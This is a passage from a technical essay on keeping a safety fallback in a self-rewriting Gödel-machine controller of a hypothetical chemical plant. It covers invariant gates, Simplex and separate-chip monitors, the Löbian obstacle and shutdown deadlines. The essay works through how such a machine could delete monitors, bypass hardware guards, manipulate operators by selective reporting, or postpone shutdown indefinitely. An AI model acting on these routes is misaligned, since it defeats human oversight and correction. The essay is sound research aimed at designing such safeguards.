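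Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of the axioms has a proof. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. This inference is right in principle for a computer whose finite states and rules are fully known, although the shortest proof may be far too long to find. It is too strong for the chemical plant, because the axioms don't fully describe the reactor. The lack of a proof shows only that some reactor consistent with the axioms would violate the property, and the real reactor might not be one of those.

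### Useful rewrites that the gate refuses

An invariant gate blocks some rewrites that would have been harmless. The utility gate let the machine adopt a new controller that was worth 500 extra units but had no fallback. Under the invariant gate, the machine has to wait for the version with a fallback, which gains 475 units. The machine therefore forgoes 25 units if everything goes well, and all 500 if it never finds the second proof.

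*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* points out that an agent can't tell from a failed proof whether the rewrite is wrong or the proof is incomplete. Its agent can respond by changing the program to make the proof easier. In the plant, the best such change is to keep the fallback separate from the planner, as in the simplex architecture. The machine then has to prove only that the planner cannot interfere with the monitor or the hand-over. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a post by a former doctoral student of Necula's, notes that safe programming languages largely automate one such isolation proof, which shows that a module uses only the memory it has been given access to.

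Isolation matters most for planners that nobody can analyze. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that provably compliant programs will generally not be neural networks, because neural networks are too messy inside to verify. With a separate fallback, a neural network could still run the reactor under the behavioural invariant, since the proof doesn't cover how good the network's decisions are. This doesn't work under the hereditary invariant if the network can also order new equipment. Some refusals are unavoidable in any case. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no gate that always gives an answer can accept exactly the right rewrites when those rewrites can refer to the gate.

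### Wrong and outdated invariants

The gate protects only what the invariant describes. As *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* puts it, "a proof is only as good as the theorem that it proves". *Infinity Machine* reports that the operators had written two faulty verifiers, which remained exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them.

If the invariant is too weak, the target theorem still applies, so the plant keeps whatever protection $u$ provides. The invariant is also easier to get right than $u$, because the designers can describe a gauge, a valve and a vent without assigning a value to every harm an explosion might cause. But an invariant that requires the wrong thing can make the plant more dangerous. If the plant switches to a product that overheats when it stands still, an idle reactor is no longer safe, and the gate will block any rewrite that keeps the coolant flowing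 by keeping the reactor running.

Invariants can also go out of date while remaining true. Suppose the limit is a reading of 290 on a gauge marked in pounds per square inch, and the operators later replace the gauge with one marked in bar, on which the same pressure reads 20. The software still closes the valve whenever the reading passes 290, and the machine can still prove that it does, but the pressure must now reach 14.5 times the old limit before that happens. Today's self-rewriting agents have similar trouble with outdated safety conditions.

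If the invariant freezes the fallback's code, the machine can't repair a fault in it either. The behavioural invariant permits repairs, but the machine also has to prove that they raise $u$. Suppose the vent sometimes sticks, and a better hand-over that tries a second vent would lower utility by 1.5 units, before counting the damage it prevents. If $u$ counts 1,000 units of damage and the trigger has a probability of 0.001, the repair prevents at most 1 unit of expected damage, so it fails the target theorem even if the first vent never opens. An invariant gate can keep a fallback that $u$ undervalues, but the machine won't improve it unless the improvement raises $u$.

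### Who may change the invariant

People therefore have to make repairs and set new limits, through some authorised way of changing the invariant. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "meta-contracts", which set conditions, such as a vote, for changing other contracts. At the plant, the rule might be that the machine replaces $I$ when it receives a message signed with the operators' key. The closure condition applies to this rule too, because if $J$ does not cover it, the machine can rewrite the rule and then sign its own amendments.

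Even with the rule protected, the machine gains 1.05 units if the operators agree to drop the fallback. It can't forge their signature, but it can try to influence them, for instance by reporting every false alarm and none of the near misses. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and they warn against giving small groups too much power because this makes those groups targets. So the invariant gate again gives the machine a reason to manipulate whoever controls the button, which utility indifference was supposed to remove.

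Designers can make manipulation harder. Eisenach and colleagues separate duties, so that nobody who can write a risky change can also approve it. When a person approves a build script, their system ties the approval to a fingerprint of the exact bytes the person read. Any later edit cancels the approval, so an agent can't get approval for one text and then use another. The fingerprint doesn't help if the person misunderstood the text.

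Another option is to let the machine tighten the invariant on its own but require a signature to loosen it. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets a similar goal, a gate that "can learn without loosening itself", and describes carrying its original safety core through six further releases. After the change of gauge, the machine could lower the limit from 290 to 20 without a signature. But if the first gauge had been marked in bar and the new one in pounds per square inch, the old limit of 20 would stop the reactor at a fourteenth of the permitted pressure. Raising the limit would need a signature, and if the operators had lost the key, the plant could never run at its normal pressure again.

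## Keeping the fallback outside the code that can be rewritten

An invariant gate is part of the software it guards, so a single false theorem about a new program could lead the machine to remove both the gate and the fallback. Designers could avoid this by putting the fallback where the machine cannot write, for instance on a separate chip. Zhang and colleagues argue that only a boundary outside the program can protect a safeguard unconditionally.

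### No internal hard invariants

Their argument rests on a model of self-modifying programs. Each program consists of a working body and a description of that body, from which the program can reconstruct its own source code. The body has three regions:

- the *kernel*, which runs the self-modification loop;
- the *parameter block*, which specifies an evaluator $V$, a modification operator $M$ and a limit on simulation steps;
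- the *payload*, which can hold any other code or data.

In each round, the program $p$ reads its own source code, simulates itself up to the step limit, evaluates the result with $V$, and uses $M$ to write its successor:

$$p' = M(V(f(p)))$$

Here $f$ is the simulator. The evaluator serves as the gate, and in the version that matches a Gödel machine, it accepts a rewrite only if given a proof of the target theorem.

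A *trajectory* is a finite sequence of these steps. Zhang and colleagues call it *viable* if every program before the last one has the standard layout and still runs the loop. A viable trajectory is not necessarily safe. Its programs may all lack a fallback, and the last one may be any text, even one that crashes immediately.

Their Theorem A1 states that, for any starting program of this kind and any source code, some viable trajectory leads from one to the other, and that every region of the body changes along some viable trajectory. To prove this, they use an evaluator that accepts everything. The program steps through all possible payloads, shortest first, until the payload contains the desired source code. A modification operator that always outputs this code then installs it as the new program.

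From this they derive a corollary titled "No internal hard invariants". Let $I$ be a region of the source code that encodes a safety rule. The corollary has three parts:

1. Some viable trajectory rewrites $I$.
2. The evaluator protects $I$ only softly, because some viable trajectory rewrites the evaluator too, and its veto then disappears.
3. Unconditional preservation of $I$ requires an enforcement boundary outside the program, such as hardware or an institution, that the program cannot write to.

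Zhang and colleagues apply the corollary to Gödel machines as well. They recommend regular outside audits and a human veto over self-modifications, with the veto equipment kept where the program can't reach it.

### What the corollary means for an invariant gate

The trajectory in the proof depends on an evaluator that accepts everything. A plant controller with an invariant gate has a stricter evaluator, which rejects any rewrite that lacks a proof of the invariant $J$. To follow the trajectory, the controller would first have to replace its gate, and under the closure condition the gate blocks that too. Any trajectory from a program that satisfies $J$ to one without a fallback must include a step where $J$ is lost, and the machine never takes that step if the gate works and the axioms are true.

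The definition of a step creates another difficulty for the theorem. A program's own $V$ and $M$ determine its successor, so each program has only one possible successor. For example, a program whose $M$ always returns the source code unchanged fits the definition but never changes. Theorem A1 is therefore true only if "some trajectory" includes trajectories the program would follow with a different $V$ and $M$. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that a stricter evaluator restricts which trajectories the system actually takes, but not which source codes it could reach in principle.

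The same distinction applies to a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step. It never reaches 7, although its memory can hold that number and another program could put it there. Whether a fallback survives likewise depends on the rewrites the machine actually makes. The corollary does not refute the invariant gate, because it shows only that some sequence of rewrites would remove the safeguard if the gate allowed it.

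Zhang and colleagues rely on similar protection. They prove that the version of their program that matches a Gödel machine inherits Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, a result that also depends on an evaluator in rewritable code. If such an evaluator can guarantee that rewrites are optimal, a gate can guarantee that they keep the fallback, as long as its assumptions hold.

As the corollary states, this protection is still conditional. It requires true axioms, a correct proof checker and hardware that executes instructions properly. A memory fault that sent control to *switchprog* too early would start a rewrite that the machine had not proved safe. A fallback on a separate chip could still work after such a fault, but it has its own conditions.

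### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have long used a simple, verified controller to guard a complex one. The computer scientist Lui Sha calls this "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have verified and a fast one that they cannot verify. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, delete or change any. A checker then tests whether the list is in order, which takes less work than sorting it. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final output is correct whatever the fast program does, so a Gödel machine could take its place and rewrite itself freely.

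Checking a command to a physical plant is harder because the harm may come later. In the Simplex architecture, a decision module therefore checks whether the command would leave the plant in a state that the simple controller can handle, and switches control to that controller when necessary. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies all safety limits, and *recoverable* if the simple controller, starting from that state, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. The decision module has to switch while the state is still recoverable, so engineers commonly add a margin for how far the state can move between checks.

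Suppose the plant's reactor can withstand 25 bar, and the pressure may rise by another 4 bar after the feed valve closes and the vent opens. If pressure is all that matters, the highest recoverable pressure is 21 bar. If the decision module checks once a second and the pressure rises by at most 1 bar per second, the module has to switch at

$$25 - 4 - (1 \times 1) = 20 \text{ bar}$$

At 24 bar the reactor would still be intact, but it would be too late to save it.

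Some decision modules also return control to the complex controller once the system has recovered. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that a safe switching rule depends on how engineers characterise the recoverable region. The module switches too late if they make the region too large and interrupts work unnecessarily if they make it too small.

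Engineers do not have to verify the complex controller. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), they certify the simple controller and the decision module in advance. Sha lists three properties that they need to verify:

- *Protection:* faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software that connects the parts.
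- *Timeliness:* the simple controller runs within its time limits.
- *Fault tolerance:* the simple controller works correctly despite every fault that the engineers have assumed possible.

Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers do not have to repeat this verification when the complex controller changes. A Simplex fallback verified once could therefore guard a million versions of the plant's software, while an invariant gate needs a new proof for every rewrite.

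Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one. The secondary controller is based on Boeing 747 control laws that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

Spacecraft have a related arrangement called safe mode. After a serious fault, a spacecraft typically switches off non-essential equipment, turns its solar panels toward the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. It must keep its power and radio systems running, because engineers could not recover it without them.

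### Moving the fallback to separate hardware

Early Simplex designs ran all three parts as software on one computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes the decision module, the plant loses that protection. A Gödel machine can also rewrite its operating system, and a software-only Simplex fallback would be part of $p$ too.

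*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) uses a version that puts the simple controller and the decision module on a separate chip, designed to keep a plant safe even if an attacker gains full control of the main computer. One of the motivating cases is Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers. In one instance, it took motors that normally ran between 807 and 1,210 Hz and set them to 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz, while the operators' screens showed normal operation.

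A separate chip needs its own pressure gauge and its own connections to the valve and the vent, and its commands must override the Gödel machine's. If the chip's pressure readings first passed through the machine's software, a rewrite could alter them and leave the plant unprotected.

*S3A* also uses the control code's running time to detect attacks, and its prototype detected changes as small as 0.6 microseconds. This timing test would not suit a Gödel machine, which may speed up its code for good reasons. Mohan and colleagues assume that the software rarely changes and that only authorised staff can access the chip. The plant's designers could drop the timing test and keep the pressure check, but they would still have to control access to the chip.

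Moving the monitor to its own chip also gives the machine less reason to disable it. The monitor no longer uses 2 units of the machine's computing time, so the break-even damage falls from 2,050 units to 50. If $u$ counts 1,000 units of damage, the machine gained 1.05 units by deleting the old fallback but would lose 0.95 by disabling the new one. The machine would still gain by disabling a shutdown button that forfeits 10,000 units of future output, unless $u$ counted at least 10,000 units of damage.

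Schmidhuber bases the optimality theorem on having no unmodifiable software, but the theorem still holds with the fallback chip because the axioms can describe the chip as part of the environment. The machine's rewrites are then optimal for a plant that has this fallback.

### Building around the boundary

The chip guards one reactor, but Schmidhuber also allows a Gödel machine to build new hardware. A plant controller that can order equipment could set up a second reactor without a chip. It could also install pipes that bypass the guarded valve and a plug that blocks the vent. It could do this without writing to the chip, and perhaps without rewriting its own software.

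On the night of the 8,000-unit batch, the machine stood to gain about 3,000 units by suspending the fallback. The chip prevents that, but if the bypass and the plug lower utility by 100 units, the gain on the first such night exceeds that loss.

The machine could also accidentally make the chip's switching rule unsafe. If it installed a stronger pump that let the pressure rise by 3 bar per second, a pressure of 19.9 bar at one check could be 22.9 bar at the next. After the further rise of 4 bar, the reactor would reach 26.9 bar, more than it can withstand, even though the chip had followed its verified rule exactly. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on a model become invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. Engineers therefore need to repeat the verification after a change to the plant, although they can skip it after a change to the machine's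 software.

The corollary's requirement that the program cannot write to the boundary must therefore hold for the machine's whole life. It would fail if the machine persuaded a technician to replace the chip with one that accepts the machine's commands. Ruling this out means proving an invariant about people and equipment, which is harder than proving one about code. But physical changes give people more time to react. A rewrite may take a fraction of a second, while new pipes take days to install and an inspector can see them.

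### Restraint and motive

Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could and then rely on restraining it. Designers can block only the methods of resistance they foresee, and a machine smarter than they are might find others, even if its limits seemed solid to them. Soares and colleagues also want a machine to repair broken safety measures, or at least to tell its programmers about them. A chip cannot make it do either. If the vent sticks shut and the machine gains from that, it has no reason to report the problem, so people have to find it themselves.

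The alternative is a utility function that gives the machine no reason to resist. Soares and colleagues had not found one that met all their requirements, and utility indifference also fell short. Designers who rejected outside restraint would therefore rely on a method that nobody had yet made to work.

Defenders of outside enforcement can answer by combining it with careful design of $u$. Hobbs and colleagues intend their safety mechanisms to add to confidence in the main controller, not to replace it. In the plant, the designers would write $u$ to give the machine as little reason as possible to defeat the fallback, and the chip would protect against mistakes in the proofs, the axioms or $u$ itself.

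The value of this combination depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose an invariant gate fails in one plant in 100 and a chip in one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in one plant in 100,000. But a machine that gains from defeating both will search for ways to make them fail together, so joint failures could be much more common. Even an imperfect utility function makes the other layers more reliable if it reduces this motive. A utility function does not help if the layers share a mistake, such as the same wrong pressure limit.

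Adding an outside layer can also cause the machine to delete an inside one. Suppose $u$ counts 5,000 units of damage, so that deleting the fallback in $p$ would lose 2.95 units. The designers then add a chip that works in 99 percent of emergencies and describe it correctly in the axioms. The fallback in $p$ now matters only in the remaining 1 percent, so deleting it gains about 1.95 units, and a machine with a utility gate would delete it. Designers who want to keep both layers would need an invariant gate for the fallback in $p$.

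## Whether a machine can prove that its successor will keep the fallback

An invariant gate helps only if the machine can find the proofs that the gate demands. Suppose the plant controller is considering a faster successor with the same kind of gate. The successor will later adopt programs that nobody has written yet. To show that those programs will keep the fallback, the controller has to prove that the successor adopts only what it has proved safe, and that whatever the successor proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents. They found that an agent built in the most straightforward way cannot prove that its successor's proofs are true, a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle.

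### An agent that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work through the obstacle with a simple agent in two parts. A suggester proposes actions. It may be clever, but nobody has to trust it. A verifier checks the suggester's proofs. The agent also has a baseline policy, $\pi_b$, which supplies a default action for every observation $o$, such as doing nothing. (They call it the "fallback policy", but it is not a fallback mode.) The suggester has to deliver an action $a$ together with a formal proof that

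$$EU(o, a) \;\geq\; EU(o, \pi_b(o))$$

where $EU$ is expected utility. The proof must use a fixed theory $T$, meaning a set of axioms and rules such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the proof is valid, the agent takes $a$. Otherwise it takes the default action. This is close to Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, with a default action in place of continuing the search.

Anyone who believes the theorems of $T$ can see that this agent does at least as well as its baseline policy, because it takes either the default action or one that $T$ proves is no worse.

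Now let $a$ be a rewrite, after which a new agent of the same kind responds to the next observation, $o'$. The new agent has its own suggester and its own baseline policy, and it checks proofs in a theory $T'$. The old agent needs a proof that this rewrite is at least as good as its default action, and Fallenstein and Soares try to construct one:

1. The value of the rewrite is the average value of what the new agent will do after each possible $o'$, plus a term for the chance that outside events interfere with the agent's own workings.
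2. If the new agent only ever took its default actions, the rewrite would be at least as good as the old default action.
3. The new agent's source code shows that it either takes its default action or has a proof in $T'$ that its chosen action is at least as good.
4. Whatever $T'$ proves is true.
5. The new agent's choice is therefore always at least as good as its default action, and so the rewrite is at least as good as the old default action.

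Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions about the world and the new baseline policy. Step 3 takes only a reading of the code. Step 4 is where the proof runs into trouble. In symbols, $T$ has to prove, for every property $\varphi$,

$$\forall n:\ \Box_{T'}\,\varphi(n) \rightarrow \varphi(n)$$

where $\Box_{T'}$ means "$T'$ proves that". The designers relied on the same assumption about $T$ when they decided to trust the original agent.

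### Löb's theorem

The new agent would most naturally keep the old theory, so that $T' = T$. If $\varphi$ is the statement $0 = 1$, step 4 then becomes "if $T$ proves that $0 = 1$, then $0 = 1$". Since 0 is not 1, this means that $T$ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent and therefore proves everything.

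The logician Martin Löb published a sharper result in 1955. If $T$ proves $\Box_T\,\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. The proof uses a sentence $\Psi$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\Psi$, then $\varphi$". Gödel's method of self-reference supplies such a sentence. The rest of the argument can be carried out inside $T$:

1. Suppose $T$ proves $\Psi$. Then $T$ also proves "if $T$ proves $\Psi$, then $\varphi$", because the two are equivalent.
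2. $T$ can confirm that it proves $\Psi$ by checking the proof, so it proves $\varphi$.
3. By the starting assumption, a proof of $\varphi$ makes $\varphi$ true.

These steps establish that if $T$ proves $\Psi$, then $\varphi$. But that is $\Psi$ itself, so $T$ has now proved $\Psi$, and $\varphi$ follows.

For the plant, let $\varphi$ be the statement that every program the successor could adopt keeps the fallback. If the controller could prove that $\varphi$ is true if it has a proof, it could prove $\varphi$ itself, even though one of those programs deletes the monitor. Fallenstein and Soares make the same argument for utility. $T$ would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new default action, so the new baseline policy would be the worst of all policies.

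A real machine reads only proofs of limited length, but a general rule about limited proofs has the same problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded form of Löb's theorem to analyze a program that cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When the program faces a copy of itself, both find the proof and cooperate, even though the conclusion is true only because they find it. For one fixed length, the controller could in principle check every text of that length to establish that no short proof is misleading, but there are about $10^{301}$ texts of 1,000 bits.

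### The machine's doubts about itself

Fallenstein and Soares then apply their analysis to the Gödel machine. They describe its default action as rewriting itself into an identical Gödel machine, which is the same as carrying on. The obstacle therefore affects both sides of the target theorem.

The machine has to compare the candidate with its unchanged self. If the candidate is another Gödel machine with the same theory $T$, the present machine cannot show that the candidate's later rewrites will be good, because it cannot prove $T$ consistent. The unchanged machine also uses $T$. If $T$ were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and the unchanged machine might accept any policy, even an optimal one. The present machine cannot rule this out, so Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot prove any action strictly better than carrying on.

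A machine in this position keeps its fallback because it never rewrites anything. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem still holds, but it covers only rewrites the machine makes.

This obstacle is unreliable protection, however, because the argument for it is informal and may not apply to a small change that leaves the proof searcher alone. The calculation that deleting the plant's fallback gains 1.05 units assumed that deletion doesn't affect which other rewrites the machine finds later. If the machine could prove that assumption, a lucky contradiction would be worth the same whether it kept or deleted the fallback, and deletion would still gain 1.05 units. The proof might be hard to find, because deletion saves computing time, which changes when the searcher reaches each theorem. Still, the obstacle is greater for a redesigned successor that reasons for itself than for a rewrite that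 removes a monitor.

### Putting off a shutdown forever

If designers let a machine assume that its successors reason correctly, it may put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent whose only goal is to get a certain button pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that its next self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so it can wait. Every later self reasons in the same way, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

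The formal version uses step 4 with $T' = T$. Pressing the button is worth 1 and is the default action, and the agent "proves" that waiting is worth at least as much. An agent that uses plain ZFC can't prove this, so it takes the default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a remedy for the obstacle must not bring back the paradox.

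The same thing can happen if each successor uses a different theory. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite series of theories that extend Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If each theory proves that all the theorems of the next one are true, then every theory in the series has only "nonstandard" models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, "the button is down at some time $t$" can be true because $t$ is one of the extra numbers, which no clock ever reaches.

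Suppose the plant's operators press the shutdown button at time $s$, and the designers have defined obedience as shutting down eventually:

$$\exists t > s:\ \text{Off}(t)$$

The controller can finish tonight's batch before shutting down, on the grounds that tomorrow's controller will either shut down or have a proof that a later one will. Tomorrow's controller can delay shutdown for the same reason. However long the plant keeps running, its log is consistent with the claim that it will eventually shut down.

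A deadline removes this option:

$$\exists j \leq k:\ \text{Off}(s + j)$$

If $k$ is 100 and the plant is still running at step 99, the controller has to shut it down at the next step, because a later shutdown does not count. An earlier controller can leave the shutdown to a successor, but each hand-over leaves less time. As with the behavioural invariant, the count must not restart after a rewrite, so the deadline has to be measured from the press.

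### Chains of theories

Löb's theorem allows a machine to trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares describe a chain of theories in which $T_0$ is ZFC and each $T_{n+1}$ is $T_n$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. A controller that uses $T_7$ can justify a successor that uses $T_6$, which can justify one that uses $T_5$. After seven rewrites the theory is $T_0$, and the same argument cannot justify an eighth. All the theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large kind of infinite set.

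Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution very satisfactory. It may be adequate for a plant with a limited life, because the designers can choose any starting $n$. Starting from $T_n$ with $n = 10^{12}$, the controller could rewrite itself once a second for more than 31,000 years. But the chain doesn't help the machine justify continuing to run unchanged, because it would still use $T_n$, which cannot prove its own consistency.

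Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, removes the limit by asking for less trust. The theories are

$$T_n = \text{PA} + \big(\psi(n) \rightarrow \text{Con}(T_{n+1})\big)$$

where $\text{Con}$ means "is consistent" and $\psi(n)$ is the statement that the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For any particular $n$, PA can check $\psi(n)$ mechanically. If ZFC is consistent, the check always succeeds, so $T_5$ proves that $T_6$ is consistent, $T_6$ proves the same of $T_7$, and so on without end.

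The sequence avoids Gödel's theorem because PA can prove $\psi(n)$ only for one number at a time. A proof of $\psi(n)$ for all $n$ would prove ZFC consistent, which PA cannot do. Fallenstein also shows that the theories are consistent. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent and the first proof of a contradiction had the number 3. Then $\psi(3)$ would be false and $T_3$ would add nothing to PA. $T_2$ would add only that PA is consistent, and $T_1$ and $T_0$ would each add one more harmless consistency statement. ZFC therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, $T_0$ is consistent. If $T_0$ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent. Hence if ZFC is consistent, $T_0$ is too, and so are the other theories in the sequence.

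Each theory proves slightly less than the one before it, but from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength. By that measure, the machine's mathematics does not keep getting weaker indefinitely.

Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is enough to trust its proofs of statements of the form "for every time $l$, a checkable property holds". If such a statement were false, it would fail at some particular $l$, and PA could verify the failure by calculation. The successor's theory would then prove both the statement and its negation, which a consistent theory cannot do. This argument doesn't work for statements of the form "at some time, a checkable property holds", because showing that the property fails at one time doesn't refute them.

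*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) examines how much further endless chains can go. The table applies its results to promises a controller might make after someone presses the shutdown button.

| Promise | Logical form | Endless chain in which each theory proves the next one reliable for this form |
|---|---|---|
| Off within $k$ steps, and off from then on | For every time, a checkable property holds | Exists |
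| Off at some time | At some time, a checkable property holds | Exists |
| Off for good, starting at some time | From some time on, a checkable property always holds | No program can list one, if the theories are themselves reliable for this form |

The second row shows that logic alone does not rule out an endless chain for "eventually", but the promise would still have no deadline. In the third row, "the plant will shut down within 100 steps and stay off" has a form that an endless, computable chain can support. "The plant will eventually shut down and stay off" does not, even though it sounds safer. Łełyk and Walsh also recall an older theorem about chains for consistency. If a program can list such a chain, PA cannot prove that every theory in it proves the next one consistent. The controller can justify each rewrite when it comes, but it cannot prove in PA beforehand that the method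 will always work.

### Deadlines and utilities that fit the chain

The shutdown deadline for all presses is the statement that, for every time $l$, the plant was off within $k$ steps of every press made up to time $l - k$. This statement has the right form if a program can check what happens up to time $l$. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world", which has the right form if the world is computable, because only a limited amount of computation can then take place before any given time.

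If a chemical plant is not computable in this sense, or the designers don't know its rules, they can restrict the statement to the software, as in the behavioural invariant, and require the right commands for every possible sequence of gauge readings. If the gauge has 1,000 possible readings, there are $1{,}000^l$ sequences of length $l$. No computer could go through them all, but the number is finite, which is enough for the argument. The machine would look for a shorter proof than checking every sequence.

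Utility needs more adjustment. A machine that values the distant future as much as the present may accept a loss now for a gain later, and if the gain has no date, no finite record can show that the trade was bad. Fallenstein and Soares therefore divide utility into time steps, with values between 0 and 1, and multiply each by a discount factor $\gamma_t$ so that the factors have a finite sum. The inequality

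$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_t\, EU(o, a, t) \;\geq\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_t\, EU(o, \pi_b(o), t)$$

is then equivalent to a statement about all pairs of finite times $m$ and $m'$:

$$\forall m, m':\ \sum_{t=0}^{m} \gamma_t\, EU(o, a, t) + \sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty} \gamma_t \;\geq\; \sum_{t=0}^{m'} \gamma_t\, EU(o, \pi_b(o), t)$$

After time $m$, the left side gives action $a$ the highest possible utility at every step, so if $a$ still scores lower, it is worse. Suppose each step is a year and $\gamma_t = 0.9^t$, so that a perfect future is worth 10 units. All the years after the fiftieth are worth about 0.05 units in total. If a rewrite is worse than the default by more than 0.11 units, the first 50 years are enough to show it. Each comparison can be checked if a program can calculate the figures exactly. A machine with a known last day would not need discounting, because its sums are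 finite.

This works for "at least as good" but not for Schmidhuber's strict target theorem. One action is strictly better than another if at some time its lead exceeds everything still to come, which is a claim about some time rather than every time. The relaxed theorem has the right form, but it lets the machine delete a fallback when nothing is gained. Designers can avoid both problems by requiring a minimum gain, such as 0.01 units, because "better by at least 0.01" again either holds for every pair of times or fails at some particular pair.

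### Probabilities instead of proofs

Other researchers have tried to avoid Löb's theorem by changing how the agent reasons. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents Paul Christiano's approach to the problem that mathematical systems can prove only weaker systems sound. It uses probabilities in place of proofs, but according to Fallenstein and Soares, the procrastination paradox affects it in almost the same form. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) models agents whose knowledge is always true but who do not always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in this logic, but a controller with this limited self-knowledge would still need another reason to accept step 4. More recently, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period.

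The most developed of these replies is *Understanding Trust* by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025). Their agents maximise expected utility and need no proofs, and the paper builds on Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The agents follow updateless decision theory, meaning they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before making their observations. In the main theorem, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It only has to know that its later self will use the same decision rule, without predicting what that self will choose.

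Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the response to only one observation. The agent must also judge the value of its future best choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They present the results as mathematical sketches.

Another assumption fails outright in the plant. Demski and colleagues require that a self-modification be worth exactly as much as behaving the same way without it, so reward can depend only on the agent's actions, not on how it computes them. But the monitor's computing time lowers $u$ even if the trigger never fires and the plant behaves the same with or without the monitor. A controller could therefore strictly prefer to delete the monitor, and the theorem would not apply.

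### Conditions the machine can check for itself

The obstacle arises only when a machine has to rely on proofs it has not seen. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent which delegates to another has to affirm in advance every judgement the other might make. The first agent can avoid this by letting the second search for proofs but not act on them, then checking each finished proof. The paper suggests that a self-modifying machine be allowed to rewrite only certain parts of its source code.

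The rule that the fallback's bytes must stay unchanged is a restriction of this kind. Suppose the gate runs a candidate only if the candidate's fallback and gate code match the current ones. If every program must go through the gate to start, the controller can prove by ordinary induction that every later program on that computer will contain the same fallback and gate. It doesn't have to assume that what its successors prove is true, because the gate compares code and doesn't rely on proofs.

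This shows only that the code survives. To show that the behaviour survives, the controller must also prove that any program containing these bytes brings the reactor to its safe state. That can be true only if the rest of the software cannot interfere, for example because the frozen code runs first on every control cycle, reads the gauge itself and has sole command of the valve and the vent. The controller could then rewrite its planner any number of times without meeting the obstacle. However, it could never improve the frozen code, and the guarantee would not cover a second controller that the planner orders from a supplier.

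The invariant $J$ covers both the fallback and the gate. Its requirements for each are facts about the new program, which the controller can prove from that program's code without assuming that the program's own proofs will be true. The machine can therefore keep passing this part of the gate with the same theory $T$. It cannot prove that all later programs will keep the fallback, because one of them might "prove" $J$ from a contradiction in $T$. Designers who believe that $T$ is consistent and describes the hardware correctly can draw that conclusion themselves, and if they are right about $T$, the fallback will last even though the machine cannot prove it.

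The wording of the invariant therefore matters. If the designers instead demand a proof that every later program will keep the fallback, the gate may reject even an exact copy of the present machine. Under either wording, the machine must still prove the target theorem, which compares whole futures and so depends on what its successors will decide. It may be unable to do so for a rewrite that provably keeps the fallback, even if that rewrite would have made the plant safer and more productive.

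## What any automatic test of rewrites must miss or refuse

The plant's designers cannot build an automatic gate that accepts every possible rewrite that keeps the fallback, refuses every one that breaks it, and always reaches a decision. This limit follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, and would hold even without the Löbian obstacle.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether it has that property. Closing the feed valve whenever the pressure reading passes the limit is one such property.

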